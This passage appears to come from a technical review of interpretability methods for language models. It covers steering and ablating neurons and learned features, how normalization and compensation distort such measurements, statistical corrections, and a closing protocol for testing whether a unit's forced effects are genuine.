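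Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, and forced features at every token position. When they set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Their experiments on code are more informative, because they tested several predictions about the same feature. One feature activates on many kinds of programming error, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Forcing it to 3 times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. Forcing it to −5 times its maximum on code with a misspelled variable made the model predict the corrected code's output. With a slightly different prompt, the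 model rewrote the code without the mistake, though this depended on the details of the prompt. In another experiment, they forced a feature for addition while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. These results would be hard to explain if forcing a feature only made a few words more likely.

However, these are selected examples, and the forced values are far outside the natural range. Templeton and colleagues typically needed such values to get interesting results. They suspect that forcing a feature alone has less effect because it is normally active together with several related ones. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the feature had little influence at its usual values.

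The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to labeling the feature "Golden Gate Bridge". It accepts the label at very high activations, but points out that the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own automated ratings. Templeton and colleagues found that weaker activations include other landmarks and similar bridges, and argue that the strongest activations have the most impact on the model. Forcing the feature to 10 times its maximum tests the label only at the high end, where it fits best.

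### Predicting the effect on other features

Templeton and colleagues judged most of their results by reading the model's replies. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) predicted how changing one feature would affect the others, then compared those predictions with the measured effects. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer research model.

Their features come from a transcoder, which learns to compute an MLP block's output from its input, instead of rebuilding a single vector. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If aₘ is the list of feature activations at layer m, and Dₘ→ₗ turns them into a contribution to layer l, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

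ŷₗ = Σ over m ≤ l of Dₘ→ₗ aₘ

Replacing every MLP block with these predictions gives a "replacement model". The best one for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues add back the reconstruction errors and, as in RelP, fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this kind of replacement model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt, because the errors are specific to it.

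The input to each feature is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. An attribution graph shows these contributions as links. The link from feature s to feature t has strength aₛ·wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is how much t's input changes when s rises by 1.

To include indirect routes, they take the absolute value of every link and scale the links into each feature so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the influence of every feature on every other is

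B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose a feature for "Texas" supplies 10% of the input to "say Austin" directly, and half of the input to "say a capital", which supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin". The influence of "Texas" on "say Austin" is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

The test of these predictions has five steps:

1. Choose a feature that is active on the prompt and set it to zero.
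2. Recalculate the MLP outputs without its contribution, over a range that starts at the feature's own layer and ends two layers later, and hold them at those values.
3. Run the remaining layers, keeping attention patterns as they were on the original run.
4. Record the change in each later feature as a fraction of its original activation, ignoring the sign.
5. Compare these changes with the influences from the graph, and repeat for every other feature in the graph.

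The Spearman correlation averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. It would be 1 if the graph's ranking of features by predicted effect always matched their ranking by actual change, and about 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

This is good agreement for such a large number of predictions, but the test is less demanding than an ordinary forcing experiment. It doesn't check whether a feature grew or shrank, because the influence measure has no sign. It includes only features that were already active, so it can't detect concepts that the intervention introduces. It also turns features off rather than forcing them high. Some of the agreement is nearly automatic. If the graph links A to B and B to C, removing A's contribution almost has to change B, because the link was calculated from the same fixed weights, so the test is informative mainly when it checks whether C changes too.

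The case studies do test the direction of effects. For the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer on separate paths. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a final digit of 6. This suppressed later features for the last digit but left those for size mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model then answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the graph did not predict the exact answer.

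### How agreement falls with distance and strength

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model for that prompt, then compared the effects at each later layer. The changes pushed activations along random directions, directions that features read, and directions that earlier features write. Features that had been inactive before a change could become active in the replacement model.

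One layer after the push, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 of the size of the change. With a cosine of 0.8, even perfect scaling would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error is in the direction. Over more layers, the direction gradually became less accurate and the size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the replacement model's fixed rescaling factors are the cause. In the original model, lengthening the residual stream vector makes the next rescaling step shrink it more, but the replacement model leaves this out.

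Even the 0.8 may overstate how well the transcoder predicts the MLP's response, because a vector added to the residual stream stays there in both models. The two changes would share that part even if the prediction were bad.

The strength of the push matters for a similar reason. The two models agree perfectly when the push is zero, and Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate only near its starting point. But they often needed strong pushes to change the output, so they often had to test the graph where they would expect it to be less reliable. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the single feature for "say A as the second letter" hardly affected this answer, but pushing the feature to −5 times its original value did.

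Most of the other failures come from things the graph leaves out:

- Attention patterns are fixed, so the graph can't explain why the model looks at one word and not another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it shows that the model copied the letter B but not how it knew that 1945 was correct.
- Reconstruction errors can hide most of the computation. When a request for malware used strange capitalisation, nearly everything active on the scrambled words was error, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.
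- Inactive features are missing, although their inactivity may be important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining a made-up answer means finding out why the "can't answer" features stayed off.
- One concept may be split among many features. On twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active every time.

Features that share a concept can hide each other's effects, like the redundant units described earlier, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand and change them together. This often produces clearer effects but, as in *GAN Dissection*, doesn't show which features in the group matter.

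### Effects outside the target

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) took 29 features related to bias or political views from the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet and tested how steering them affected the model's answers to questions about social bias, politics and general knowledge. Steering between −5 and 5 on the researchers' scale had relatively little effect on general knowledge scores, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range.

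Many features affected topics beyond those their labels suggested. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, even though the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points.

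It isn't clear how much of this the dictionary causes. The concepts themselves may be linked, since people who oppose abortion are also more likely to favour restricting immigration, and a model trained on human writing will have learned this. Anthropic also found that prompts written to shift political answers had side effects comparable to those of steering. But the features all concerned related subjects, so the experiment doesn't show how far an unrelated feature, such as one for bridges, would shift the same answers.

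Some features had useful effects. Steering towards "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered measured age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a worse trade-off in Phi-3 Mini, where strengthening refusal also made the model refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning.

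Anthropic attributes some of the surprises to the researchers' choosing features by the text that activates them. A feature that responds to discussions of bias does not necessarily make the model more or less biased. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish features that mainly recognise words in the input, which are common in early layers, from features that promote particular words in the output, which are common in late layers. A feature that recognises the word "bridge" may be a poor choice for making a model write about bridges.

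Selecting features by their estimated effect on the output should work better than selecting them by activation. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that the effect of ablating a feature had a correlation of only about 0.12 with its activation but 0.81 with its attribution, a gradient-based estimate of that effect. Attribution works for features that are already active. For an inactive feature, a researcher could estimate the effect from the slope along dᵢ, or force the feature and look at every token whose probability changes.

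Learned features may also not be the best way to control a model. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform them in practical applications. Templeton and colleagues found the opposite when they compared features with directions calculated from a few examples. In seven cases where steering with a feature had worked, the calculated direction worked about as well in two and failed in the other five. But choosing only cases where the feature had worked favoured features, and a method trained on more examples might have done better.

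### Does the network use the feature?

An autoencoder can find patterns that the network never learned to use. Text is full of regularities, so an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights might also produce features that respond to recognisable words or topics. If so, a feature whose activating texts share a word or topic is weak evidence that the trained network represents that concept.

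Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a related problem in trained networks. They compared the features of a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B with their random starting directions. Features that closely matched a single neuron had turned almost completely away from those directions, but the others still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. Two unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to 0. With a different training method, most of the active features moved far from where they started.

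They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other dictionary. Many of the rest may each belong to just one of several equally good descriptions of the same activations, in which case it would be odd to credit any of them with a particular piece of computation.

Forcing helps here because it tests the network's response as well as the dictionary. If forcing a feature promotes its concept far more than equally long pushes in random directions, the direction dᵢ is meaningful to the later layers. But forcing a feature bypasses its encoder, just as forcing a neuron bypasses its gate. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, the encoder directions were the ones that stayed close to their random starting values. A feature could therefore push the model in a meaningful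 direction when forced, yet normally switch on at arbitrary times. Ablating it on texts that naturally activate it would test the encoder and the direction together.

### Are features or neurons more predictable?

In the later layers of language models, a learned feature and a single neuron are often nearly the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and looked for features whose encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Forcing one of them should have almost the same effect as forcing its neuron in the matching direction.

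Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how an MLP block's output responds to a slight change in its input, and compared this with the response that the transcoder predicts. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using only the features that match neurons gave the same result, while using only the remaining features gave about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons did at least as well as using the full transcoder. The 0.3 similarity is much lower than the 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found, perhaps partly because it covers only the MLP's own response, though the transcoders also differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions.

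Other direct comparisons give mixed results. Learned features mostly did better in Surkov and colleagues' image edits, while Arora and colleagues found that neurons and features worked about equally well on subject–verb agreement. Ameisen and colleagues found that replacement models made from transcoders were better than models that keep only the strongest neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same at first. After they trained one linear correction for the neurons' combined output, however, the neurons predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the transcoders did. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more accurately, so some of what they capture may hardly affect the model's predictions.

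In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the correct units are known because each MLP output is a sum of a few known neuron vectors. A transcoder's vectors were 52.6% more similar to these neuron vectors than an autoencoder's were, which is a reason to prefer transcoders when studying an MLP's computation. But because this model was designed so that neurons are the correct units, the result doesn't show whether features would be better units than neurons in an ordinary model.

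None of these studies compares how accurately researchers can predict the effects of forcing matched neurons and features to high values. For now, neurons seem the better default in the late layers of language models, because they have no reconstruction error and account for most of what transcoders get right about small changes. Features are more promising when no single neuron matches the concept. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The feature they selected for a phrase activated most strongly on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the selected neuron almost never did.

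Another of their examples would make a good test. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and no neuron is devoted to red. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons and respond to red much more selectively. A researcher could force each of the three neurons separately, then one of these features, and list the tokens that become more likely in each case. If the feature promotes words for red and little else, while each neuron also promotes unrelated words, the feature would be the better unit for that concept.

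## How large forced values distort the measurement, and how to check

When a researcher forces a unit to a large value, some of the effects come from the size of the change rather than from the unit's concept. An equally large change in a meaningless direction would cause those effects too.

### Concepts that shrink although the unit never touches them

A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before most blocks read it, and again before calculating the logits. The two common methods, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, divide the vector by a number proportional to its length, though LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries. This division keeps only the vector's direction. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes the effect on a forced neuron with a right triangle, where the two shorter sides are the original stream and the neuron's added vector, and the hypotenuse is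 the new stream.

Suppose the stream has length 10 and forcing adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. Rescaling the stream to its old length then halves every component that was already there. A component that represented French would be half as strong, even though the neuron's vector doesn't overlap with it. A researcher who saw the drop could wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses French.

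If the added vector is s times as long as the stream, each of the other components shrinks to 1/√(1 + s²) of its original size.

| Added length relative to the stream | Share of other components that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 1.25 | 62% |
| 1.73 | 50% |
| 3 | 32% |

Small pushes cause almost none of this distortion. But the *Neuron Persona Library* began with vectors 1.25 times as long as a typical stream vector. These would shrink everything else by more than a third if they were perpendicular to the stream, as most directions nearly are in a space with thousands of dimensions.

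A longer stream also weakens the later layers' influence. These layers receive a rescaled copy of the stream, so their outputs stay about as long as before, but the model adds those outputs to a stream that is now twice as long. After the final rescaling, each output contributes roughly half as much as before.

*Leverage Is Not Reach* adds that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalize an MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream. This limits how far one neuron can move the stream, but it also means that forcing one neuron high shrinks the contributions of the others in the block. If the other neurons' contributions add up to a vector of length 5 and the forced neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 50, normalization leaves the others with about a tenth of their usual strength. Forcing one neuron very high can therefore come close to ablating the rest of its layer.

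Some neurons normally work through rescaling. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write largely in directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. They change the stream's length, so the final LayerNorm shrinks or enlarges all the logits together. This makes the model more or less certain but hardly changes how it ranks the tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the loss substantially but had little effect on which tokens the model predicted. Someone who forced one of these neurons and recorded only the probability of "Austin" might call it an anti-Austin neuron, even though it would also lower the probability of any other confident answer.

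To measure the distortion, a researcher can repeat the run with the scaling factors frozen at their values from the unforced run. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for the final rescaling. If S is the scaling factor before the intervention and S′ the factor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

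where the logits are centred so that their average is zero. In the example above, S/S′ is 0.5, so a token with a logit of 8 that the neuron doesn't affect falls to 4. With S frozen, it stays at 8. Freezing has its own cost, because it makes the model compute in a way it never normally does, so it is best to report both results.

Softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities, can also distort the measurement. Because probabilities must sum to 1, raising one lowers the others. Suppose three tokens have equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.33. Raising the first logit by 2 gives that token a probability of 0.79 and cuts the others to 0.11 each, though their logits have not changed. The ratio between their probabilities is still 1. If several tokens become less likely by the same factor, the simplest explanation is that the unit promoted other tokens.

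Softmax also affects the curve for the target concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that the target concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve as researchers strengthen a steering vector, though other concepts' probabilities may not. As in the earlier log-odds example, a unit that raises a logit by the same amount at every step would also produce this curve. A flat stretch at either end is therefore not evidence of a threshold inside the network.

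### Effects that reverse at higher values

Normalization can even make a neuron that promotes a token appear to suppress it. Suppose "Austin" leads "the" by 2 logits, the stream has length 10, and a neuron's perpendicular vector adds 0.05 to that lead for every unit of its length. If forcing adds a vector of length t, the lead after rescaling is

(2 + 0.05t) × 10/√(100 + t²)

At t = 2.5, the lead rises slightly, to 2.06. At t = 17.3, it falls to 1.43, because rescaling removes more of the original lead than the neuron adds. Pushing equally far in the other direction lowers it to 0.57. A researcher who tried only the two large values would conclude that pushing the neuron in either direction works against "Austin".

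In an exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, adding between 0.25 and 2 to one neuron's activation increased the lead of "Austin" over "the" by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Large changes in either direction reduced that lead sharply. Normalization is a plausible cause, especially in a Gemma 2 model, but the study did not isolate its effect. The result also depended on the comparison token. Ablating the neuron reduced the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" but increased its lead over "Sacramento", perhaps because the neuron promotes capitals in general.

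Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured responses to different forced values more systematically. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has an activation of a on one statement and a′ on its partner, setting it to v gives a dose of

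λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

At a dose of 1, the neuron keeps its own activation, a; at −1 it takes its partner's, a′; and at 0 it is halfway between them. Suppose a is 4 and a′ is 1. Setting the activation to 0, the most common form of ablation, is then a dose of about −1.7, which overshoots the partner's value. So zeroing a neuron doesn't simply remove its information, and the dose it amounts to differs from prompt to prompt.

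They then measured how much 81 units in later layers contributed to the verdict at different doses. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with dose between −1 and 1. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect). Beyond −1, the response levelled off. Measurements within the natural range can therefore predict one another, but extrapolating from an extreme value back to a normal one is risky. If a neuron's effect levels off, dividing the effect at ten times its normal activation by ten will underestimate its normal effect.

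Raising and lowering an activation by the same amount can also have different effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that ablating a learned feature affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling its activation did, even though both interventions change the activation by the same amount.

### Different values for different concepts

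The concept a researcher finds might also depend on the forced value. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied entries of the hidden state in GPT-2 and other models on labelled texts, such as news articles sorted by topic. Each unit's activations for a given topic roughly followed a bell curve. In many units that responded strongly to several topics, the curves were centred on different values and only partly overlapped, though in others they overlapped completely.

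NeuronLens zeroes a unit only when its activation is in the range typical of the target concept. Compared with always zeroing the unit, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, with similar damage to the target. Some of this reduction is automatic, because the method leaves the unit unchanged on many texts about other topics. The result therefore doesn't show that later layers treat, for example, an activation of 1 as sport and an activation of 3 as business.

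Haider and colleagues did not force units to high values, but their results suggest a useful experiment: forcing a unit to the middle of each activation range, and then above all of them. If different ranges stand for different concepts, each middle value should promote a different concept, and the value above all the ranges might promote none. If higher values only promote the same concept more strongly, the ranges probably reflect only how strongly each topic activates the unit.

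Stronger amplification can also make an effect less specific. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) selected the 0.5% of neurons most specific to each emotion in three models that recognise emotions in speech. With their two best selection methods, amplifying the neurons for one emotion improved recognition of that emotion by about 2 to 3 percentage points and reduced recognition of the others by less than 1 point on average. Amplifying random neurons had almost no effect. As they increased the amplification, the gain for the target emotion grew, but recognition of other emotions began to change.

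Zhao and colleagues suggest that the groups of neurons for different emotions may compete. When they doubled the activations of all the emotion neurons, Kimi-Audio's accuracy on one dataset fell from 57.4% to 53.2%, while doubling a random set left it at 57.1%. But the combined set contains the neurons for several emotions, so doubling it may have been a larger intervention than doubling the random set. Amplifying two groups at a time, and comparing the results with those for random sets of the same total size, would test for competition more directly.

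### Normal values in abnormal combinations

A forced value can produce an unnatural internal state even when it is within the unit's natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose two units' natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1). Each value is normal for its unit, but the combination is about 1.41 from the centre, well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues extend the proof to nearly every shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the units, where any value of one unit can occur with any value of the others.

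They also found that three common kinds of intervention shift a model's internal states away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if nothing that matters to the claim responds to it, for example because the next layer's weights cancel it, but harmful if it activates a pathway through the network that ordinary inputs never use.

Such a route could mislead a researcher. Suppose units a and b always rise and fall together, and a later unit computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Forcing a to 3 while b is 0 gives the later unit an activation of 2. If the later unit promotes state capitals, the experiment will seem to confirm that a produces capitals, although a never does so on ordinary inputs. Checking a and the later unit separately would not reveal the problem, because each may have a value it could plausibly take.

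Grant and colleagues reduce the divergence by adding a penalty when they train an intervention, but forcing a neuron involves no training. A simple alternative is to measure how far the forced state is from the nearest states that ordinary inputs produce, and compare this with the usual distance between natural states. A large distance is a warning, though it doesn't show whether the difference is harmful. A stronger check is to find inputs that naturally raise the unit to the same value, as Tigges and colleagues did with generated texts. If the concept grows in both experiments, the effect of forcing is less likely to come from an artificial route.

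Even ablation results depend heavily on the replacement value. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the values of half the attention neurons in OPT 1.3B, a model that originally predicted 55% of next tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 45% when they used each neuron's most common value, to 42% with zeros or averages, and to between 26% and 30% with values copied from random or generated text. They argue that every ablation both removes information and adds noise, and that the noise grows with the distance from a neuron's usual value. Copied values may also do more damage because they carry information about the wrong text.

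### Small pushes that do nothing

Very small forced values can also mislead, because small changes often have little effect on a trained language model's output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment that gradually moves the residual stream, just after the first layer, from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changes at first, then changes a great deal over a short distance. Models with random weights do not have these stable regions, and the boundaries between regions become sharper with training and model size.

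A small push that has no effect may have stayed within a region where the model's prediction doesn't change. A slightly larger push could cross the region's boundary and switch the prediction, so the last small increase would seem to have caused the whole change. Averaging the effect over many prompts hides these jumps, because prompts near a boundary respond strongly and the rest barely respond. Plotting the readout at every forced value, separately for each prompt, would show them.

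The width of a region also depends on the direction. To study this, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates the stream's activation vector towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant. Because the stream doesn't grow, later layers keep their usual influence, but the other components still shrink. For example, rotating a stream of length 10 by 60 degrees gives the same result as adding a perpendicular vector of length 17.3 and rescaling the sum to length 10. Either way, the other components are halved.

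### Compensation by later layers

Most of the evidence for compensation comes from ablation rather than forcing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed factual statements. Sometimes a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Later MLP layers that normally reduce the leading token's logit also reduced it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

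Rushing and Nanda found compensation for individual attention heads across several models, but the amount varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

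Rescaling accounts for some of this. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the final LayerNorm amplifies what is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and ablation shortens the stream by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02. Removing a contribution of 0.5 then lowers the logit by only 0.31. By the same formula, forcing a unit to add 0.5 while lengthening the stream by 2% raises the logit by only 0.29. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as approximate.

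They also found neurons that partly erase what earlier components add. If a head adds x to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head changes the logit by only 0.3x. Forcing the head's output higher should also trigger more erasure. In their closest test of this, they multiplied the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium by three and added it to the stream that the head itself reads. The head's direct contribution fell. Some other heads did the opposite and contributed more.

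Ahmad and colleagues explain compensation differently. In their true-or-false task, most of the later units that responded to the main neurons were already opposing them before any intervention. Weakening a main neuron reduced this opposition in proportion, which only looked like a backup switching on. On this account, forcing a main neuron further in its usual direction should increase the opposition, at least within the natural range. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda do, but they studied a single task and mostly much smaller components.

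A researcher can measure compensation by subtracting the unit's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is measured by holding the later blocks at their original outputs while forcing the unit. The result may depend on the context. In *GAN Dissection*, for example, forcing door units did not make doors appear in the sky.

### Random directions and untrained networks

Random pushes help separate the effect of a unit from the effect of a large intervention. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing one learned feature very strongly made the stream 1.57 times as long and left it with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the original. That is almost exactly the similarity expected from a push at right angles to the original stream, since 1/1.57 is 0.64. Pushes in fifty random directions distorted the stream by the same amount but led to different outputs,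 so the size of the distortion couldn't explain the feature's effect by itself.

The strength of an intervention also needs a common scale. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) expresses it as a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector, which makes results from models of different sizes comparable. The paper also sets out three requirements for a causal claim about a direction. For example, a Paris direction should make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, a Tokyo direction should do the reverse, and random directions should do neither.

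However, random directions may be too easy to beat. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* cites a finding by Gurnee that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed a model's predictions more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Models seem to be less sensitive to random directions than to some structured ones, so a unit could have a larger effect than any of a hundred random vectors even if it's unrelated to the concept. Other neurons from the same layer are a harder test because the model uses their output vectors.

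Another useful check is to run the whole analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to predict social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The 2025 paper describes a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. On 300 film-review sentences, some of its activation patterns correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

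Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but it may not remove the probe's success. Even random weights preserve some information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can use it. It is therefore better to compare the trained model with the untrained one than with chance.

Neither example involves forcing, but the same mistake would be easy to make with it. Forcing any neuron in an untrained model will make some tokens more likely than others, and an automated labeller might find a theme among the top ten. Repeating the whole experiment, including the labelling, on an untrained copy of the model would show how often this happens. The effect sizes may not be comparable, though, because untrained models lack stable regions.

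### Correcting for the number of concepts

If a researcher forces one unit, measures 1,000 concepts and counts every change with a p-value below 0.05 as an effect, about 50 concepts would pass even if the unit affected none of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 here. This makes false positives rare, but it can miss real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i/m, where m is the number of tests. Every result up to the last one below its threshold passes. With 20 tests, the first three thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075. If the three lowest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.02 and the rest are above 0.05, the first two pass. Bonferroni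 would accept only the first. Ahmad and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate across all the later units they tested in each model, not just the promising ones.

Statistical significance is also a low bar. Almost any intervention slightly changes almost every token's probability, so with enough prompts even trivial changes become significantly different from zero. A more informative test is whether the effect is larger than those of comparable random units. If the chosen unit has a larger effect than all of 99 random ones, its p-value is 1/100. That is reasonable evidence for one concept chosen in advance, but it would not be significant after correcting for 1,000 concepts. The practical solution is to search for concepts on half of the prompts, pick one, and test only that concept on the other half.

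### A protocol

1. Record the unit's activations on several thousand ordinary inputs. Force it to about seven values between its 1st and 99th percentiles, and plot the readout for each input as well as the average. If an effect appears only at more extreme values, report it as an effect of extreme values.
2. Force the unit in both directions. If a concept shrinks both times, repeat the runs with the scaling factors frozen before concluding that the unit suppresses it.
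3. Ablate the unit on inputs that normally activate it, using both zero and its average value. If the two results differ a lot, the replacement value is responsible for part of the effect.
4. Repeat the sweep with 100 random units from the same layer, forcing each to its own percentiles, and with 100 random directions that add vectors of the same length as the chosen unit's. With seven values and 200 prompts, this takes about 280,000 runs.
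5. Vary the wording, the subject and the position of the intervention. Report the concept's starting probability and how often the effect had the opposite sign. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, the neurons selected for an emotion in one language barely overlapped with those selected in another, so evidence from one kind of input may not generalise.
6. Force suspected partners separately and together, and calculate the second difference. Use moderate values. In the models where Ahmad and colleagues found two main neurons, changing both had more effect on later units than the sum of the separate changes, but only at low doses.
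7. Count every concept, unit and forced value that could have produced a publishable result, and correct for that number. The count should include the combinations that someone tried and then dropped.
8. Before running new inputs, write down the expected direction and approximate size of the effect. The new inputs should differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the claim. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons*, for example, selected neurons using eight languages and tested them on French, German, Persian and Russian. For a supposed state-capital neuron, the new inputs could include questions where naming a capital would be wrong.
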